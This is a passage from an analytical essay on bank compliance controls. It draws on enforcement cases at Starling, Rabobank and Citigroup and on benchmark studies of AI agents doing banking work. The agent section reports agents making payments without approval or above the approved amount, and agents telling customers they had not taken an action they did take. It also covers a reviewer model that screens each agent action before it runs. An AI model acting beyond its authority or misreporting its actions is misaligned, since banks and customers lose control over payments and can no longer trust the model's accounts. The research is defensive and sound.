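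The power to suspend the system matters most when analysts notice a pattern of mistakes, so a bank has to decide who may use it. At the invented bank, a complete stop would create about 67 hours of extra work a day, so few junior analysts would dare to order one. A narrower power is easier to use. Suppose any two analysts can suspend automatic closure for one type of alert until the next working day, and this sends 25 alerts back to analysts. At the earlier costs per review and per missed case, each suspension costs $625, and suspensions pay for themselves if at least one in 80 prevents a missed case.

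Banks cannot force the authorities to say what became of a report, but they can tell a junior analyst what the second-level investigator concluded and show her any of her closures that a later test found to be wrong. Access rules may have to limit the details, since some investigations are confidential even inside the bank. Feedback to analysts should include their own reversals that proved right, or they will hear only about their failures and may start escalating everything.

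To preserve analysts' skill, a bank can have them regularly work on cases without the agent's summary or recommendation. If each of the invented bank's 26 analysts spent 5% of their time this way, they would complete about 500 alerts a month at 20 minutes each. Mixing in old cases with known answers would show whether their unaided work was getting worse. Some of the alerts could be the random ones that the bank already needs analysts to decide for comparison with its software.

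## Do built-in limits hold in practice?

A software limit is more reliable than a human reviewer only if it exists, has the right setting and covers the case. Supporters consider such limits more reliable because reviewers can get tired, fall behind on their targets or lose their skills. But some banks never built the limit into their systems. In others, it became looser over the years, or staff could click past it. AI agents add another problem because they may act outside a limit that exists only in their written instructions.

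### Starling's missing limit

In September 2021, Starling Bank agreed with the FCA to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its anti-money-laundering controls. The agreement defined higher risk in 20 detailed requirements and added six related ones. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), Starling then opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 customers it should have refused.

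Starling had built part of the limit into its software, which accepted only British addresses and sent applicants with identity documents from certain countries to a manual queue. But nobody told the engineers who had to change the systems about the agreement. Senior managers had different ideas about which of them was responsible for it, and the bank had no formal programme for checking whether it was complying. Some of the reports managers received were about getting the restrictions reduced or removed.

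A check in the account-opening software could have blocked any application that met one of the definitions. A separate program could have compared each day's new accounts with the same definitions to catch any the first check missed. Starling began daily testing in January 2023 and had automated it by the end of May. Breaches then fell sharply, but Starling did not report a month without one until April 2024.

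These checks would have taken some engineering time, and Starling would have lost the income from the customers they refused. The FCA calculated that Starling earned £900,000 from those customers, or about £18 each. The fine was nearly £29 million, though it also covered failures in sanctions screening. To maintain the checks, Starling would have needed a named senior manager responsible for the limit and compliance staff to turn each definition into rules engineers could program.

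Two other controls at Starling existed but did not work. One was supposed to keep out customers the bank had removed over financial crime. In July 2022 the bank discovered that this control had not updated correctly and that 294 of these people had opened new accounts. Starling had previously filed suspicious activity reports on 161 of them.

The other was sanctions screening. From July 2017 to January 2023, a wrong setting made the software compare individual customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people on the sanctions list, those with British citizenship or residency. At least one listed person opened an account. The software was running the whole time, so staff could truthfully have told a manager that the bank screened its customers.

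The bank would probably have found both faults if it had submitted the details of a removed customer and of a listed person living abroad each day, and checked that the software stopped both. Such planted tests cost almost nothing to run, but someone outside the engineering team has to choose the names and act when a test fails. A warning alone may not be enough, since the FCA told Starling in March 2021 that the bank was screening only against people with known links to Britain, and Starling took nearly two more years to find the faulty setting. In its response to the fine, Starling Bank (2024) fully accepted the FCA's findings and apologised.

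### Limits that grew looser

Rabobank's California subsidiary kept a "verified list" of customers whose alerts staff could clear without further review. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2018), the subsidiary admits that staff were told to skip the review even when a customer's activity no longer matched what the bank had verified. The list grew from fewer than ten names before late 2009 to more than 1,000 by 2012. High-risk customers, including one of the biggest depositors at a branch two blocks from the Mexican border, made at least $100 million in suspicious transactions without the bank reporting them or closing the accounts in time.

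The subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct an examination by the OCC, not to keeping the list, and agreed to forfeit $368.7 million. The facts it admitted explain why the list grew. For parts of 2011, three people had to review about 2,300 alerts a month. If each worked 130 hours a month, they had about ten minutes per alert. Managers set daily targets that they knew staff could not meet while investigating properly, and told staff to aggressively add customers to the list.

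The list was an instruction to staff, so it is not an example of a software limit failing. A software setting would have been more dangerous in one way, because the alerts would have disappeared without anyone opening them. But software could also have limited the list's growth by recording the activity the bank had verified for each customer, sending any alert outside that pattern to an analyst, and removing each name after a year unless someone renewed it.

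Renewal would have been expensive. If checking one customer takes two hours, checking 1,000 customers would take 2,000 hours a year, the work of about 1.3 analysts, in a department that sometimes had only three people reviewing alerts. The bank would have had to hire staff or shorten the list. The managers who ran the monitoring unit were also the wrong people to maintain the limit, because every name added to the list reduced their unit's workload.

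An independent owner would also have needed protection. In 2012, a new executive responsible for the compliance programme warned senior management about its failures. The subsidiary put the executive on leave in February 2013 and ended their employment in July.

Securities trading provides a clearer example of staff loosening a software limit. Citigroup Global Markets, Citigroup's London-based trading company, had a control that suspended orders for a share if its price moved more than 5% after the order arrived. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to the company, staff raised the limit to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed it again until after a trading error in May 2022, when the company restored the 5% limit within four days.

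An expiry date would have prevented this. The software could return a temporary setting to its old value after, say, 90 days unless a named person renews it with new evidence. This would require a short review every quarter and cause some unnecessary suspensions if a setting expired during a volatile week. The desk that raised Citigroup's limit also had to release suspended orders, so it had the same interest in a looser limit as Rabobank's monitoring managers. Someone in risk management should have had to approve each renewal.

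### Citigroup's 711 warnings

The error that led to that review is also a trading case, not a money laundering one. It is useful here because the same order encountered both limits that staff could override and limits they could not.

On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value. This created an order for $444 billion across 349 stocks. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override.

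*Final Notice* (2024), from the Bank of England's banking supervisor, the PRA, distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks, which traders can override. Traders could click through the soft-block pop-up "with ease". In the incident it describes, hard blocks on individual stocks stopped orders worth $248 billion. Another window then displayed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

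The trader in this case approved a sale more than 3,000 times larger than intended, even though the screen displayed the total, which it had not done in Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders. Displaying the right number helps only if the person stops to read it, and staff are less likely to do that after a window full of warnings they can dismiss with one click.

Further automatic controls blocked or suspended orders worth about $170 billion. Together with the hard blocks, they stopped or interrupted about 94% of the original order by value, although many of the suspended orders had already begun to trade. The people monitoring trades did much worse. One team escalated none of 284 alerts about large orders, and another emailed 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

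The trader noticed the error by checking a separate risk system, which showed a large, growing position that should not have been there. By then, about 14 minutes after the order went in, the company had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and the FCA and PRA fined it nearly £62 million in total.

A hard block on the value of the whole order would have prevented the error entirely. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but nobody had installed it in London. The company added it there 11 days after the error. A $4 billion limit is about 69 times the sale that the trader intended, so it would rarely inconvenience anyone, but it would also let through a $3 billion error. Somebody responsible for controls in both offices would have had to compare their settings to notice the gap. The PRA also criticised the company for testing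 each system separately instead of following trades from one system to the next.

A compliance department faces a similar risk when staff can close alerts in bulk. Suppose an analyst wants to close 50 duplicate alerts but sets the filter wrongly and selects 5,000. If the system only shows a warning, an analyst who dismisses such warnings every day will probably dismiss this one too. A hard block at 200 alerts will prevent the mistake, though the analyst will occasionally have to split a legitimate batch or ask a manager to release it.

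### AI agents and written rules

The software that processed Citigroup's order did what its designers programmed it to do. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so a bank also needs to know how often it breaks a rule that nothing enforces.

Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, tested four current models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, such as funding loans and reconciling payments. Each model attempted each task eight times. In half of the tasks, the agent worked with a simulated bank employee who could supply information, approve requests and change the instructions. Before making certain payments, the agent had to obtain approval and confirm that it had been granted. Rupawalla audited nine tasks for breaches of this rule and counted only the attempts in which the agent actually made a payment or took another action that needed approval:

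| Model | Tasks without an employee, fully correct | Tasks with an employee, fully correct | Attempts that broke the approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 36.5% | 17 of 64 (27%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 42.5% | 13 of 63 (21%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 44.0% | 11 of 61 (18%) |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 36.5% | 0 of 67 |

In 31 of the 41 breaches, the agent acted without prior approval. In the other ten, it had approval for a different amount. For example, Gemini once transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650, even though it had read that a new request was still pending.

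Grok completed the fewest tasks without an employee but never broke the approval rule, so skill at the work is a poor guide to whether an agent stays within its authority. Even with no breaches in 67 attempts, Grok's true breach rate could be as high as about 4.5% by the rule of three. The real uncertainty is greater because the attempts repeat the same nine tasks.

A payment tool that looked up the approval and refused any payment that did not match it would have prevented all 41 breaches. However, payments would wait whenever nobody answered a request, and harmless differences would also stop the work. Five of GPT-6.1 Sol's breaches were payments $20.47 below the approved amount. The team that runs the payment tool would have to update the check whenever the bank changed its approval procedure.

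But checking an agent's permissions does not ensure that its work is correct. In one task, agents had to credit a customer for returned payments and charge the related fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, they deducted the fees from the credits and then charged the fees again. Crediting and charging were both part of the job, so the agents made this mistake without exceeding their authority. Rupawalla concludes that banks should not yet let agents do financial work unsupervised.

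*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) examines whether the software around a model affects how well the model follows rules. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, gave four medium-sized open models an operations manual based on EU law and tested them in 3,120 short customer conversations. The simulated bank never blocked a forbidden action, so the results show what the agents did without hard limits.

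The agents broke a rule in 9.6% of conversations when they had the whole manual in view. The rate fell to 6.4% when a second copy of the same model reviewed each action and message beforehand and could block it. This check did not make the agents refuse more legitimate requests, but the system processed about 1.8 times as much input text. Huyut chose many cases close to the edge of a rule, so agents would probably break fewer rules in ordinary work.

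Agents almost never broke rules about the order of steps, such as checking a customer's identity before revealing information. They did much worse on rules that required counting days. They were right on only 67% of requests to withdraw from a credit agreement, which customers could do within 14 days, and the reviewing model did not improve this figure. Like the three approvers at Citibank, it probably shared the first model's misunderstanding.

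An ordinary program can count 14 days without error, so the tool that processes withdrawals should do the counting and refuse late requests. This would be cheap to build, but legal staff would have to tell the engineers whenever the period or its exceptions changed, and at Starling that kind of communication broke down.

How an agent finds the rules also affects how well it follows them. Agents with the full manual handled every transfer-screening case correctly, while those that had to search for the relevant section got 90% right. When the search did not return a relevant section, agents broke rules in 17.1% of conversations, compared with 10.3% when it did. A bank with hundreds of policy documents cannot give an agent all of them at once, so it has to test the search as well as the model.

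In 26% of the violations, the agent took the action and then told the customer it had not. This analysis was exploratory, but it gives banks a good reason to audit the action log as well as the conversation.

Other tests had similar results. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), sixteen models worked on customer-management tasks and passed every check on forbidden actions in 91.2% of the 2,640 trials that had at least one prohibition. *CXBench* (2026) covers 120 customer-service tasks in banking and other regulated fields. Huyut reports that 80.1% of its runs that reached the right outcome broke the rules along the way. A bank that checked only outcomes would have counted those runs as successes.

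Agents also fail because they cannot work out what the policy requires. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes 97 banking tasks in which the agent has to find the rules in about 700 documents. By July 2026, leading models had published scores of around 25%, and the best models reached only about 40% even when researchers gave them the right documents. These scores count every kind of failure, so a failed task doesn't necessarily mean that the agent broke a rule.

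Better design can make up for a weaker model. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that worked from one fixed set of instructions with agents whose software controlled how they moved through the policy. Over 703 customer-service conversations, the software-controlled agents followed policy much better, and with that design GPT-4o-mini outperformed the larger GPT-4o. These are old models, but the result supports building the procedure into software instead of waiting for a model that follows instructions more reliably.

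### Missing limits or failed limits?

Supporters can reply that in most of these cases the limits were missing rather than faulty. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped every order they applied to, but the bank lacked the block that could have stopped the rest. Rabobank's list had no software limit. The agents in *Bank-World* broke a rule that the software did not enforce. On this view, the cases support software limits by showing what happens without them.

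The reply is largely right about Citigroup and the agents, but it fits Starling less well. Starling's control against former customers was in place but stopped working, and its sanctions software ran with the wrong setting for five and a half years. Citigroup also had a limit on price movements, but it was set at three times its original level.

It is also inconsistent for supporters to apply this defence only to software. They can blame almost any failure on the bank not installing the right limit, but someone could just as easily say that reviewers would have caught every mistake if the bank had given them enough time and information. Both claims may be true of an ideal bank. To choose between reviewers and software, a bank needs to know how each performs with the staff, budgets and old systems it has.

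People can make mistakes when they install limits. Suppose a bank has to build 26 requirements into its software, the number in Starling's agreement, and has a 97% chance of getting each one right. If mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 26 right is 0.97²⁶, or about 45%. Testing each requirement before launch would raise that chance considerably, which is why Hsu and colleagues want a claim about an agent's controls to fail if a control appears in the documents but not in the running system.

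A limit with a wrong setting lets through every case the setting misses until somebody notices, while even weak reviewers stop some mistakes. But a bank can test a limit far more easily than it can test its analysts. One planted name from abroad could have revealed Starling's screening fault in 2017, whereas estimating an analyst's catch rate takes dozens of planted cases.

A bank cannot learn from enforcement cases how often limits fail, because regulators do not publish notices about limits that worked. The agent tests count successes as well as failures, but they mostly measure whether agents obey written rules, not how reliably software enforces them. Such software can also block legitimate work. Huyut cites a 2026 study by Ahn and Kim in which an added guardrail blocked violations but also refused too many permitted requests.

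How long a limit lasts probably depends on how much work it creates. Citigroup could add its $4 billion block within days because honest trades rarely reach that size, so nobody had a reason to want it looser. A tight limit on Rabobank's verified list would have sent alerts back to three overworked people every day. A bank should expect steady pressure to loosen any limit that sends work to people, as with Bank of America's threshold.
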